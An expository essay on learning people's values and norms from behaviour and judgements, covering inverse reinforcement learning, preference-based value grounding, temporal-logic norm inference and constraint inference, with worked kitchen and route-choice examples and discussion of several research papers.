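A driver's angle describes only how the driver weighs their own reward against somebody else's, but colleagues who are equally considerate can still disagree about what is right. Suppose a pot of soup has stood on the counter slightly too long. One cook wants to throw it away because a customer might fall ill, and the other wants to serve it because wasting food is wrong. Both care about safety and dislike waste, but they weigh the two differently. To detect this, an observer has to know which values are involved, which action each one supports in this kitchen, and how much each value matters to each cook.

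In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) split the problem into two stages. The first learns a value grounding, a function that scores how much an action or outcome promotes a named value in a given setting. The second learns each person's value system, which is how that person combines the grounded values to rank the options. Only the second stage uses IRL.

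### Learning what a value means

IRL is a poor way to learn a grounding, they argue, because it may show only which option is best, as it does with a cook who never errs. They rely instead on experts, who compare two trajectories at a time with respect to a single value. If A(τ) is the total score of trajectory τ on that value, the expert's answer is

y = exp A(τ) / ( exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′) )

An answer of 0.5 means the two trajectories promote the value equally, and an answer near 1 means τ promotes it far more. Training then adjusts a neural network's scores until they reproduce the answers.

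Their running example is a choice between two routes. The city route is quicker, but congestion makes the car burn more fuel. The scores are costs, so the number closer to zero is better:

| | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| City route | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 |

An expert comparing the city route with the highway would answer 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. The network can infer from these answers that the routes differ by 0.3 on efficiency and 0.8 on sustainability. The experts have to give the size of each difference because a driver's weights determine how much one difference counts against the other, and "the city route is quicker" could mean quicker by a minute or by an hour.

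Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the network fits the answers perfectly and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect any comparison. But few people could answer that one route is 0.57 more efficient than another. The suggested substitute is to have people rate each trajectory on a scale and apply the formula to the ratings. The unit of measurement then depends on how widely the raters spread their ratings, which affects what the weights mean.

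### What one choice of route reveals

If a driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the city route scores 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −5.6, and the highway scores 2 × (−2.1) + 1 × (−1.2) = −5.4. The driver takes the highway, even though it is worse on the value they care about most, because it saves a lot of fuel and takes only slightly longer.

An observer has to reason in the other direction. Let w be efficiency's share of the total weight, so that sustainability's share is 1 − w. The highway wins if

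−2.1w − 1.2(1 − w) > −1.8w − 2.0(1 − w)

which simplifies to w < 0.8 / 1.1. All the observer learns from this choice is that efficiency has less than about 73 per cent of the total weight. A driver who cares about nothing but fuel would have taken the highway too.

Further choices can narrow the range. Suppose that on another trip the same driver takes a route that gains 0.6 on efficiency and loses 0.4 on sustainability. That choice implies that w is above 40 per cent, so w lies between 40 and 73 per cent. A hundred more choices between the original two routes would not narrow the range further if the driver always took the highway.

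Whether efficiency is "twice as important" also depends on the units. If the experts had scored time in units half as large, every efficiency score would double. The driver with weights of 2 and 1 would then have weights of 1 and 1 while driving the same way, and the choice of the highway would show that efficiency had less than 57 per cent of the weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give a similar warning. An observer can compare two drivers' weights by scoring both on the same scale, but one driver's weights are hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

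### Fairness in two senses

The method starts from a complete list of the relevant values and assumes that everyone in the group understands each of them in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that this assumption can fail for fairness, which may mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. Suppose a cook always passes the onion to a colleague who has recently handed something over, and never otherwise. This cook is fair in the first sense but leaves an idle colleague with nothing to do. An observer who has learned the second meaning will therefore infer that the cook gives fairness little weight, when the cook only defines it differently.

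The scores also have to add up across steps. This suits fuel, but an equal division of work depends on the whole evening, so the state would need to include a running total of who has done what. The method combines the values in a weighted sum with no negative weights, so enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another, which some people would reject for some values.

The strictest assumption is that people choose rationally and consider factors outside the listed values only to break ties. Under this assumption, a cook who keeps the onion because of a sore wrist would appear to care little about fairness. The observer could add comfort to the list, as the experiment with drivers does, but comfort and efficiency are often personal preferences rather than moral values. The algorithm estimates a weight for everything on the list, whether or not it is a moral value.

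### Firefighters in a tower and drivers in Shanghai

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise can evacuate people, fight the fire, contain it, prepare equipment or learn more about the building. The two values are "professionalism", which means following good firefighting practice, and "proximity", which means saving lives at all costs. Evacuating people scores well on proximity but can score badly on professionalism, for example when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building.

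For each value, the network learned from 10,000 comparisons. Its scores then ranked random pairs of trajectories correctly more than 98 per cent of the time, whatever the balance between the two values. The second stage used maximum-entropy IRL to estimate how much weight six firefighters with different priorities gave each value, and every estimate was within about 0.002 of the true weight. For example, a firefighter's weights of 0.4 and 0.6 were estimated at 0.401 and 0.601.

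The second simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 stretches of road and three values. Here the estimates were much less reliable. The table shows four of the ten simulated drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency:

| True weights | Inferred weights | Preferences between routes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
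| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The first driver gives sustainability no weight, but the algorithm assigns it 15 per cent and underestimates the weight on efficiency by a third. The inferred weights still reproduce every driver's routes perfectly, apart from ties, so the error isn't a failure of training. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so weight can move between efficiency and sustainability without changing the route. The first driver's average trip differs by at most 0.002 on any value from that of the third driver, who weighs all three values equally.

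Correlation may be only part of the explanation, because the firefighters and drivers also chose differently. The simulated firefighters sometimes took the second-best action, exactly as often as the algorithm expected, and this is informative. The drivers always took their best route, so each choice gave only a limit like the 73 per cent above. When two values are correlated, few choices set them against each other, so the limits stay wide.

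A wrong estimate does little harm as long as the roads stay the same. But suppose the city opens a low-emission route that is 1 unit worse than the old one on efficiency, 4 units better on sustainability and equally comfortable. The inferred weights predict that the first driver will switch, for a gain of 4 × 0.148 − 0.447 = 0.145. In fact the driver will stay on the old road, because switching means a loss of 0.67 under the true weights. An assistant that booked the new route for this driver would be acting on a concern for the environment that the driver doesn't have.

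Both simulations were also easier than real life. In the IRL stage, the algorithm received each agent's exact policy instead of a recording of its behaviour, so there was no sampling error. The network that learned the meanings of the three road values took only the fuel, comfort and time scores themselves as inputs. The agents satisfied every assumption because the researchers had programmed them to. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results apply to real data, and their main plan is to find a real setting with enough data.

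Some of the same researchers have since moved away from inferring values from recorded behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) calls that approach "risky" for the reason they gave about groundings. Their new algorithm learns from simulated agents' comparisons of trajectories, both on each value and overall, and sorts the agents into groups with similar weights. In a driving simulation with 28 agents and 14 different value systems, it found four to six groups, whose weights predicted the agents' overall preferences 91 per cent of the time. But its grounding of comfort agreed with the agents' comparisons only 75 per cent of the time. An algorithm can therefore predict overall preferences while misrepresenting one of the values behind them.

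### Asking about the trade-offs

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) nearly reverses this division of labour, using behaviour to learn the competing goals and questions to learn their weights. It first learns a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations using adversarial IRL, in which one neural network learns to imitate the expert while a second learns to tell the imitation from the original and supplies the reward. It then shows someone pairs of trajectories and asks which is better. It starts with all weightings equally likely, updates their probabilities after each answer, and picks questions that will rule out many weightings whichever way the person answers. For the driver whose weight on efficiency lies between 40 and 73 per cent, a good question would compare two routes that are equally good at a weight of about 57 per cent.

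In one test of MORAL, a simulated agent had 75 steps in which to escort six lost people to safety and use a fire extinguisher. The researchers wrote the reward for using the extinguisher by hand, and MORAL learned the reward for helping people from 50 demonstrations. A program compared pairs of trajectories, always preferring the one that saved more people and using the time at the extinguisher to break ties. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. A rival system that learned everything from comparisons saved almost as many people but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher, even after 1,000 comparisons. The test favours MORAL somewhat, because the rival had neither the demonstrations nor the handwritten reward.

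Another test shows that a reward learned from one expert is not the same as a value. One simulated expert helped people and another cleaned floors, and both avoided breaking vases. The weight on the first expert's reward therefore applies to everything that expert does, including both helping people and avoiding vases. Peschl and colleagues then had the program prefer whichever trajectory broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both rewards penalised breaking them and no mixture of the two could favour it. This is useful protection if the experts behave well, but if they all share a bad habit, no answer about trade-offs can remove it.

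When an observer has only behaviour to go on, even two unknowns can be hard to separate. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the other player rejects it, neither gets anything. Their simulated proposer demands

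demand = v × (what its own values favour) + (1 − v) × (what others seem to expect)

The observer has to infer v and how much the proposer values wealth over fairness. The proposer estimates what others expect as the midpoint between the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted.

Suppose those two figures are 700 and 600 out of 1,000, so the expected demand is 650, and the proposer demands 600. Its own values may favour 600, with v equal to 1, or a fairer 550, with v equal to 0.5. If the other player rejects the demand, the expected demand falls to 600. The first kind of proposer will then demand 600 again, while the second will demand 575, so an observer can tell them apart by their next demand.

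Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues gave the observer the exact decision rule and let it check 19,392 combinations of the two unknowns. With between one and four rounds of data, an average of 69.2 combinations fitted equally well. With ten rounds, a single combination fitted best in 57.4 per cent of cases. Playing about eight more rounds with replies chosen to be informative raised that share to 86.7 per cent. Asking roughly two hypothetical questions instead, such as what the proposer would demand next if an earlier offer had received the opposite reply, raised it to 83.5 per cent.

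The researchers tuned the proposers to resemble people in 5,950 recorded demands and replies, but no person played against the observer. They measured whether the best answer was unique and predicted the demands well, but did not report whether it matched the proposer's true values. People's values would be harder to infer, because these proposers followed a known rule without error and had only two values. People might also struggle to say what they would have done after a different reply several rounds earlier.

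### Learning from judgements

People's judgements about what others should do are also evidence of their values. A cook who says that somebody else should share an onion gives up nothing by saying so, so the cook's own dislike of sharing need not affect the answer. Because a moral value is meant to apply to others too, such a judgement is more direct evidence of the cook's moral values than passing an onion is. It is weaker evidence of how the cook will behave, since people can sincerely endorse sharing and still not share.

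Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a model that learns from both decisions and judgements. An observer who estimates a separate altruism level for every colleague has to start again whenever a new one arrives. In their model, the concern that person i has for person j comes instead from the relationships between them:

concern of i for j = the sum of i's weights on every relationship that i and j share

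The possible relationships are being relatives, belonging to the same group or the same wider circle of cooperators, having a history of mutual help, and both being people. People also give a weight to themselves. The weights for all the relationships that apply are added together. If a cook gives a weight of 0.3 to relatives, 0.2 to members of the crew and 0.1 to everyone, the cook's concern is 0.6 for a cousin on the crew and 0.1 for a stranger. The observer can predict both before seeing the cook with either person.

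The hierarchical model estimates the typical weights in a group and each member's own weights, using each estimate to improve the other. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents and a learner who saw up to 2,000 of their choices, mostly those of its own relatives and group. The learner knew who was related to whom and who belonged to which group, but had to infer who was returning favours to whom. It soon had good estimates for the agents it saw most, but its estimates for the other group stayed uncertain. It was also slow to identify the pairs who helped each other, and made more mistakes about them.

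*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar model to real people. The data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers described the possible victims by features such as being old, female, a doctor or a pedestrian crossing on a red light. In the model, each respondent has a weight for every feature, and the probability that they choose to swerve depends on the difference in total weight between the people saved by swerving and those saved by staying on course.

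Kim and colleagues drew samples of up to 128 people from 10,000 respondents who had each judged 13 scenarios. They fitted the hierarchical model to each person's first eight judgements and used it to predict the other five. Its predictions for each person improved as the sample grew. A model that treated everyone separately did not improve, because it did not use one person's judgements to predict another's.

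Using group information can also hide an individual's values. Suppose the average weight on sparing the young in some group is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one member's eight answers alone suggest a weight of 0, with a standard error of 1. The model averages the two in proportion to their precision (4 for the group and 1 for the person), which gives 0.8. That estimate is reasonable when little is known about the person. But someone who rejects the group's view will need to give many more answers before the estimate reflects this, and until then an assistant would attribute to them a value they don't hold.

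Kim and colleagues also propose using response times, which a record of choices leaves out, to estimate how strongly a person prefers an option. In 22,451 judgements by 1,727 people in the United States, respondents took longer over the scenarios in which the model gave the two options nearly equal chances of being chosen. If response times follow the same pattern outside the Moral Machine, a driver who took the highway without hesitating would probably have a weight on efficiency well below 73 per cent, while one who hesitated would probably have a weight close to it.

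### Could an algorithm find the values by itself?

All these researchers decided in advance what the weights would apply to. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues listed the values and used labelled comparisons to define them. Peschl and colleagues sorted the demonstrations by expert, and Kim and colleagues wrote the table of features by hand. They then estimated the weights from behaviour, answers or judgements, but people had to name what was being weighted and say what it meant. The same is true of the weight that Oliveira and colleagues put on another chef having an onion.

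Much of the interpretation comes from the names given to the weights. Kim and colleagues suggest that a respondent who spares a doctor does so partly because doctors are rare and contribute to society's welfare. But the weight on "doctor" would be just as high if the respondent were impressed by doctors' status.

An algorithm could instead look for features without being given labels. Peschl and colleagues suggest learning reward functions from unsorted demonstrations by finding the different patterns of behaviour in them. Kim and colleagues suggest the Indian buffet process, a statistical model that lets the number of hidden features grow with the data. Neither group tried its suggestion.

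If an algorithm learns features without labels, no amount of behavioural data can show that efficiency and sustainability are the right pair. In the route example, suppose we replace them with their sum and their difference. The city route then scores −3.8 and 0.2, and the highway scores −3.3 and −0.9. A driver with weights of 1.5 on the sum and 0.5 on the difference gives the city route 1.5 × (−3.8) + 0.5 × 0.2 = −5.6 and the highway −5.4, exactly as before. Any driver's weights can be converted in this way, and every possible route keeps the same total.

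It can help to assume that nobody gives a value a negative weight. The sum and difference then fail as soon as the observer meets a driver who cares more about sustainability than efficiency, because that driver's weight on the difference is negative. Observing drivers on different roads can also separate features that happen to coincide on the old ones. Both would give the observer a better set of features, but the features would still have no names.

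A language model could propose the names, drawing on what people have written about values. Its proposals may depend on how it is prompted. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) combines language models with clustering to learn moral contexts from human data. With one of those models, Mistral 7B, the best number of clusters ranged from 7 to 14 depending on prompt style.

Unlabelled features could still help find what a list of values has missed. If an algorithm searched for hidden features in the behaviour of the cook who chops slowly for an apprentice, it might detect that the cook slows down only when the apprentice is watching. That would suggest that something about being watched matters to this cook. But the cook may be teaching, showing off or nervous, and the algorithm would produce the same feature and weight in each case.

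## Can it learn rules and prohibitions?

A cook may also follow a rule that can't be detected from the inferred weights. Suppose the cook at the crate shares onions by always passing one and keeping the next. The cook then passes 50 onions in 100. If the observer's states record only that the cook is holding an onion, the Boltzmann model infers that the cook has no preference between passing and keeping.

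### Rules that depend on the past

Turn-taking has the same structure as an abstract example in Arnold and colleagues' critique of IRL. The cook can be in one of three states: having just kept an onion, holding a new one, or having just passed one. The two norms are that the cook must pass the next onion after keeping one, and must not pass the next onion after passing one. The right action while holding an onion depends on what happened to the previous onion, which the state doesn't record.

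A reward function that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state always has an optimal policy that ignores history, because future rewards depend only on the current state and what the cook does from then on. If passing was best the last time the cook held an onion, it is best this time too. So no reward function on these three states can make taking turns better than every policy without memory. At most, it can make passing and keeping equally good, and then taking turns earns no more reward than choosing between them at random.

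Arnold and colleagues say that any policy without memory will break the norms half the time. That is correct for the mix of situations that a rule-abiding cook meets. Left to run by itself, such a policy can do worse. If the cook passes each onion with probability x, the share of wrong choices in the long run is

x² + (1 − x)²

because the cook goes wrong by passing twice in a row or keeping twice in a row. A cook who always passes or always keeps is wrong nearly every time. The best value of x is a half, which still breaks the rule for half the onions.

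*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tested a standard IRL algorithm on a norm about consent to care. A simulated patient can signal that they want care or that they no longer want it, and the carer must follow the most recent signal. Each signal has a 10 per cent chance of occurring at each step, so four steps in five have no signal. A program that obeyed the norm gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. In all 500 trials, the policy IRL learned from these demonstrations took the wrong action in 30 to 70 per cent of time steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the patient wanted.

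Kasenberg and colleagues blame the missing memory, but each of their states records whether the carer gave care at the previous step, which can substitute for that memory. A carer could therefore obey any signal that arrives and otherwise repeat the previous action. From the first signal onward, this policy would always be correct. It would be optimal under a reward of 1 for each action that fits it and 0 for any other.

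The algorithm probably missed this because it used one feature for each state, which let it reward being in a state but not taking a particular action there. In this task, the next state depends on the carer's action and on chance, but not on the present state. With rewards on states alone, the best action is therefore the same in every state, so the carer should always give care or never give it. Either policy would be wrong about half the time, as the IRL policy was. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the choice of features than about memory, and the three-state example is stronger evidence about memory. Relying on the previous action is also fragile, because a carer who made one mistake would repeat it until the next signal, five steps later on average.

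### Could the observer add a memory?

To add the last signal to the state, designers would have to know that it matters. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that they won't, because knowing which part of the past matters for an unknown norm is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". Recording the whole past would not help, because the person would never be in the same state twice and the observer could not generalise. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that an algorithm could learn what to remember along with the reward, perhaps using a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened, but people would find that summary hard to read.

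A designer can add a general-purpose memory, such as the last thing each person did, without knowing any norms, so the first of these answers is too strong. That memory would be enough for both the turn-taking cook and the carer. But with ten kinds of event, remembering the last three multiplies the number of states by 1,000, and it would still miss a norm that depends on something that happened an hour ago.

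An observer can sometimes also tell from the data that a model lacks a memory it needs. A model without memory gives each of the turn-taking cook's choices a probability of a half, whereas a model with a memory of the previous onion can predict every choice. After 20 choices, the model with memory gives the data a probability about a million times higher. The observer can make this comparison without knowing the norm, but the right memory has to be among the candidates. If the observer tries a million arbitrary memories, about one should fit all 20 choices by luck.

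In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that for some sets of policies, no such reward function can make every policy in the set optimal and all others worse. One of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid. Another has the same structure as a common hygiene rule, that a cook must use one board for raw meat and another for onions, where either the red or the blue board can be the one for meat. A reward function that makes both arrangements optimal has to make the two boards equally good for meat and equally good for onions, so using the red board for everything is also optimal.

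Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward function exists and, if so, constructs one. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward function, so such tasks are not isolated oddities. But the algorithm takes the task as its input, so it helps a designer who already knows the rule, not an observer trying to infer it.

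The limits also apply only when the states are fixed. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites follow-up work by Abel and colleagues in which richer states resolve a counterexample, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which a reward can express an ordering of policies. In the kitchen, if the state records which board has touched meat, a penalty for cutting onions on that board expresses the rule. The objection of Arnold and colleagues therefore holds for a fixed set of states, but not for reward functions in general. The observer still has to work out which past events the state should record, whether they use a reward or a rule.

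*Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues) reduces the computation this requires by separating the task from its context. A simulated waiter crosses a party to reach the kitchen, serving guests who want something and avoiding those who don't. The algorithm learns one reward function for each norm, along with a function that determines from the guests' status which norm is active. Computation grows in proportion to the number of norms, while the number of possible contexts can grow exponentially. However, the context has to be visible and unaffected by the waiter's actions. Turn-taking doesn't meet this condition because its context is the cook's own last choice.

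### Writing the rule down

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) searched for an explicit rule instead of a reward function, an approach called norm inference. They wrote rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually", "at the next step" and "until". The carer's norm becomes, roughly, "always, if the patient gives consent, provide care from the next step until they withdraw it, and if they withdraw it, provide none until they give it again". A standard procedure turns any such formula into an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of the parts of the past that the formula depends on, so the memory doesn't have to be specified separately.

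The algorithm judges each formula by its length in symbols and by its violation cost. To find the violation cost of a record, it deletes as few time steps as possible until the formula is true of the rest. Deleting step t adds γᵗ to the cost, so later violations count for less. The algorithm then subtracts the cost that random behaviour would have, because people should be unlikely to satisfy a good rule by accident.

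For the formula "the board is always clean", with γ = 0.9, a cook whose board is dirty at one step in ten has an expected penalty of 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. A cook who acts at random and has a dirty board half the time has an expected penalty of 5, so the difference is 1 − 5 = −4. The formula "the board is always either clean or dirty" is never violated, so both cooks have a penalty of 0 and the difference is 0. The algorithm searches for short formulas with very negative differences.

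To find these rules, Kasenberg and Scheutz used genetic programming, in which a computer repeatedly recombines and alters the best formulas found so far. In one test, an agent tried to reach a good state but succeeded only 1 per cent of the time. When the algorithm scored formulas by what happened, it usually returned a rule that nothing could satisfy. When it scored them by the actions the agent chose, it returned the right rule in all 20 runs. This is encouraging for learning norms from people who try to follow them and fail.

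In the other test, the researchers programmed a cleaning robot to keep vacuuming until the room was clean, but the algorithm never recovered this rule. In all 20 runs, it returned "the room is always clean" and "the room will always eventually be clean". Both are shorter than the actual rule, and the second also fitted the behaviour better. An observer would have mistaken a rule about how to work for a goal about the result. The search took about nine hours on a problem with only 77 states, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that IRL could probably have learned suitable rewards for both tasks faster.

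IRL failed to recover the consent norm, but Kasenberg and colleagues did not test norm inference on it. They say norm inference could recover the norm in principle, but that the search would take a long time because the norm is complex. One way to shorten the search is to ask questions that separate the remaining candidate norms, as *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) proposes.

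Kasenberg and colleagues tried norm inference on agents that had no norms. In 50 trials, an agent moved around a grid of 16 cells, each with a random reward. The algorithm inferred formulas from its behaviour, and an apprentice that followed those formulas often earned almost as much reward as the original agent. The researchers count this as a strength. They compare it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it does.

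This is a strength for copying behaviour but a problem for detecting norms, because the algorithm found rules where there were none. To show that a cook follows a rule, an observer would need a formula that predicts the cook's behaviour better than a reward function with the same memory does.

### The shortcut that nobody takes

Many rules forbid something, and these are easier to look for. If an option would clearly help someone and they never take it, they may be under a prohibition. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm. The algorithm starts with a known reward function and uses the maximum-entropy model to predict what people would do if nothing were forbidden. It then adds the constraint that rules out the most probable behaviour without ruling out anything people actually did, and repeats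 this until another constraint would hardly improve the fit. Without a stopping rule like this, the best-fitting explanation would be that everything people didn't do is forbidden.

Suppose a cook carries onions to the stove and every step costs 1. There are three routes, and the cook makes 20 trips:

| Route | Steps | Expected share of trips if nothing is forbidden | Actual trips |
|---|---|---|---|
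| Through the pastry corner | 2 | 73.0% | 0 |
| Round the table | 3 | 26.8% | 20 |
| Through the yard | 8 | 0.2% | 0 |

If the cook were free to use the pastry corner, the chance of avoiding it 20 times running would be 0.27²⁰. A ban on the corner makes the record more than 200 billion times more probable. Adding a ban on the yard makes it only 14 per cent more probable, because hardly anyone would go that way in any case. Even if the yard is banned, this cook's trips provide almost no evidence of it. Scobee and Sastry found the same thing in a simulated grid. Their algorithm failed to infer a ban on one diagonal move, because nobody had a reason to make a move that led away from the goal.

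Most people never want to poison the soup, so the fact that they don't poison it is no evidence that they consider it forbidden. This limits what an observer can learn about the most serious rules.

The inference also depends on knowing the reward. Suppose the corner is open to everyone, but the cook dislikes flour dust as much as walking five extra steps. The cook then has a 70 per cent chance of avoiding the corner on all of 20 trips, so those trips are only weak evidence of a ban rather than a dislike. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour, and that researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that the rewards are known. To tell the two apart, the observer could block the way round the table. A cook who only dislikes flour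 will then use the corner on 73 per cent of trips, while one under a strict ban will go through the yard every time.

Softer rules are harder to separate from dislikes. Liu and colleagues distinguish a hard constraint, which people never break, from a soft one, which they may break up to a certain amount on average. In a kitchen, a soft rule might allow one trip in 20 through the corner. Planning under a soft constraint is mathematically equivalent to planning with a suitable penalty for each violation, so in any one kitchen a soft rule looks the same as a dislike. Liu and colleagues also describe constraints on whole trajectories, which could express a limit such as three trips per shift.

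Scobee and Sastry tested their method on 16 volunteers walking across a room. They learned a reward function from walks through the empty room, then added an obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle of the room, although nobody had forbidden the volunteers to walk there. It also inferred three constraints that didn't exist. Scobee and Sastry's definition of a constraint covers both a speed limit and an engine's top acceleration, so the algorithm cannot distinguish prohibited actions from impossible ones.

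It also requires people to obey the rule every time. If a cook once runs through the pastry corner to put out a fire, the algorithm can no longer infer the ban, whereas a person would see the fire as an exception. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that a rigid interpretation of a norm often misses its spirit, and that learning that spirit requires common-sense inference as well as data.

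Later researchers have relaxed some of the other conditions. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, allow actions to have uncertain results and estimate how much risk the person tolerates. The demonstrations people happen to supply may reveal little about a constraint, so the algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) generates ones that should be more informative. Much of this work concerns physical safety. For example, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) includes tests on avoiding collisions.

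*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) is more relevant to social rules because it infers shared constraints together with each person's preferences. If five cooks with very different tastes all avoid the pastry corner, a shared rule becomes a more plausible explanation than a shared dislike of working there. However, they may all be avoiding a physical hazard, such as a wet floor.

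### Learning a group's rules together

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, describe a learner whose central assumption is that other people pursue their own interests while following a common set of norms. Whenever someone passes up an advantage, the learner raises the probability of any norm that would explain that choice. It pools the evidence from everyone it watches.

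Suppose a cook would take an onion from a colleague's crate 80 per cent of the time if this were allowed, and 5 per cent of the time if it were forbidden. Each time a cook leaves the onion alone, the odds that taking it is forbidden rise by a factor of 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. A learner that starts with a 5 per cent probability of a prohibition reaches 96 per cent after seeing four cooks leave the onion alone once each. If it assumes that all cooks share the same norms, it reaches the same figure after seeing one cook leave the onion alone four times. An observer who allowed for personal tastes would find the four cooks more convincing.

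Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated orchard beside a river. Agents wanted apples, which grew back more slowly as the river became polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on taking apples from other agents' land and a requirement that cleaners clean the river when it was more than 30 per cent dirty. The learner considered 68 possible norms and learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned from punishment by trial and error needed millions of steps.

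It also learned many norms that nobody was following. By the end, it had found 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of its inferred norms were real (roughly four real norms and nine false ones). More observation lowered that share, which had been 47 per cent a quarter of the way through.

Some of the false norms were near copies of real ones, such as the same duty with a different level of dirt, because the learner updated the probability of each norm separately, so finding one explanation didn't lower the probability of the others. Other mistakes came from what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the learner inferred that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, when in fact the cleaners never let it get that dirty.

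The opposite error occurred with a duty that was hard to fulfil. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, which meant chasing the cleaner around the orchard, and they often failed. The learner's confidence in this norm averaged only 0.4 at the end. It often concluded that the duty did not exist, even though the farmers were trying to fulfil it. People make allowances for such failures and can recognise that a cook who often can't find a clean cloth may still have a duty to wipe the board.

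Because the learner's rules are explicit, a person could read them and delete the false ones. Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) point out in *HAVA* that this is difficult when a neural network stores the norms in its parameters, since nobody can verify that it has learned all the important ones. They add that such methods often fail to learn which norms are mandatory. In their system, people therefore write the safety and legal rules, and the algorithm learns only the social norms from data.

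### Acceptance or fear?

A correct list of rules doesn't explain why people follow them. In the orchard, the agents didn't punish each other. They complied because the researchers had given each of them an internal penalty for breaking a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan distinguish learning what a norm requires from learning why people comply. They note that a sanction is relevant to both, because it is evidence that the norm exists and a motive to obey it. If a head chef shouts at someone for walking through the pastry corner, an observer learns about the rule but not whether the cooks accept it.

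An example from Arnold and colleagues shows what would separate the two motives. A shopper wants a trinket that is worth $60 to them and costs $30. A thief who gets caught suffers a penalty of 100. Arnold and colleagues use the example to show that IRL would learn to steal from watching thieves, but it is also useful for studying honest shoppers. Buying is worth 60 − 30 = 30, and stealing is worth 60 − 100q, where q is the chance of getting caught. Now suppose that the shopper also accepts the rule against stealing, so that breaking it has an internal cost c whether or not anyone finds out. A perfectly rational shopper will buy if

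100q + c > 30

and steal if the sum is below 30.

| Internal cost of stealing, c | 50% chance of getting caught | 20% chance | No chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buys | Steals | Steals |
| 20 | Buys | Buys | Steals |
| 40 | Buys | Buys | Buys |

In a well-guarded shop, all three shoppers look equally honest, however often they visit. To tell them apart, the observer has to change the chance of getting caught while c stays the same, just as changing the cook's colleague helped to separate altruism from a taste for passing onions. A shopper can also follow the rule partly because they accept it and partly because they fear getting caught. The shopper with c = 20 accepts the rule, but not strongly enough to follow it when there is no risk.

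The shopper responds to the risk they believe they face, so an observer who is wrong about the shopper's beliefs will misjudge c. The penalty can also include things that are hard to see, such as a colleague's disappointment. A person who obeys when there is nothing to fear may be acting from habit, perhaps one formed under an earlier, stricter head chef.

The observer's camera is another obstacle, because a cook who knows about it will always see some risk of being found out. A hidden camera would solve this problem, but it would mean spying on the cook.

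People's reactions to violations provide some further evidence. Someone who accepts a rule may admit an accidental breach that nobody noticed, or object when others break it, even when doing so is against their own interests. A reward function fitted only to the cook's own routes to the stove would not capture these reactions. But the reactions can also be strategic. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that people may punish others to signal support for a norm, and a cook who fears the head chef has good reason to be seen objecting.

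## Can it detect conventions?

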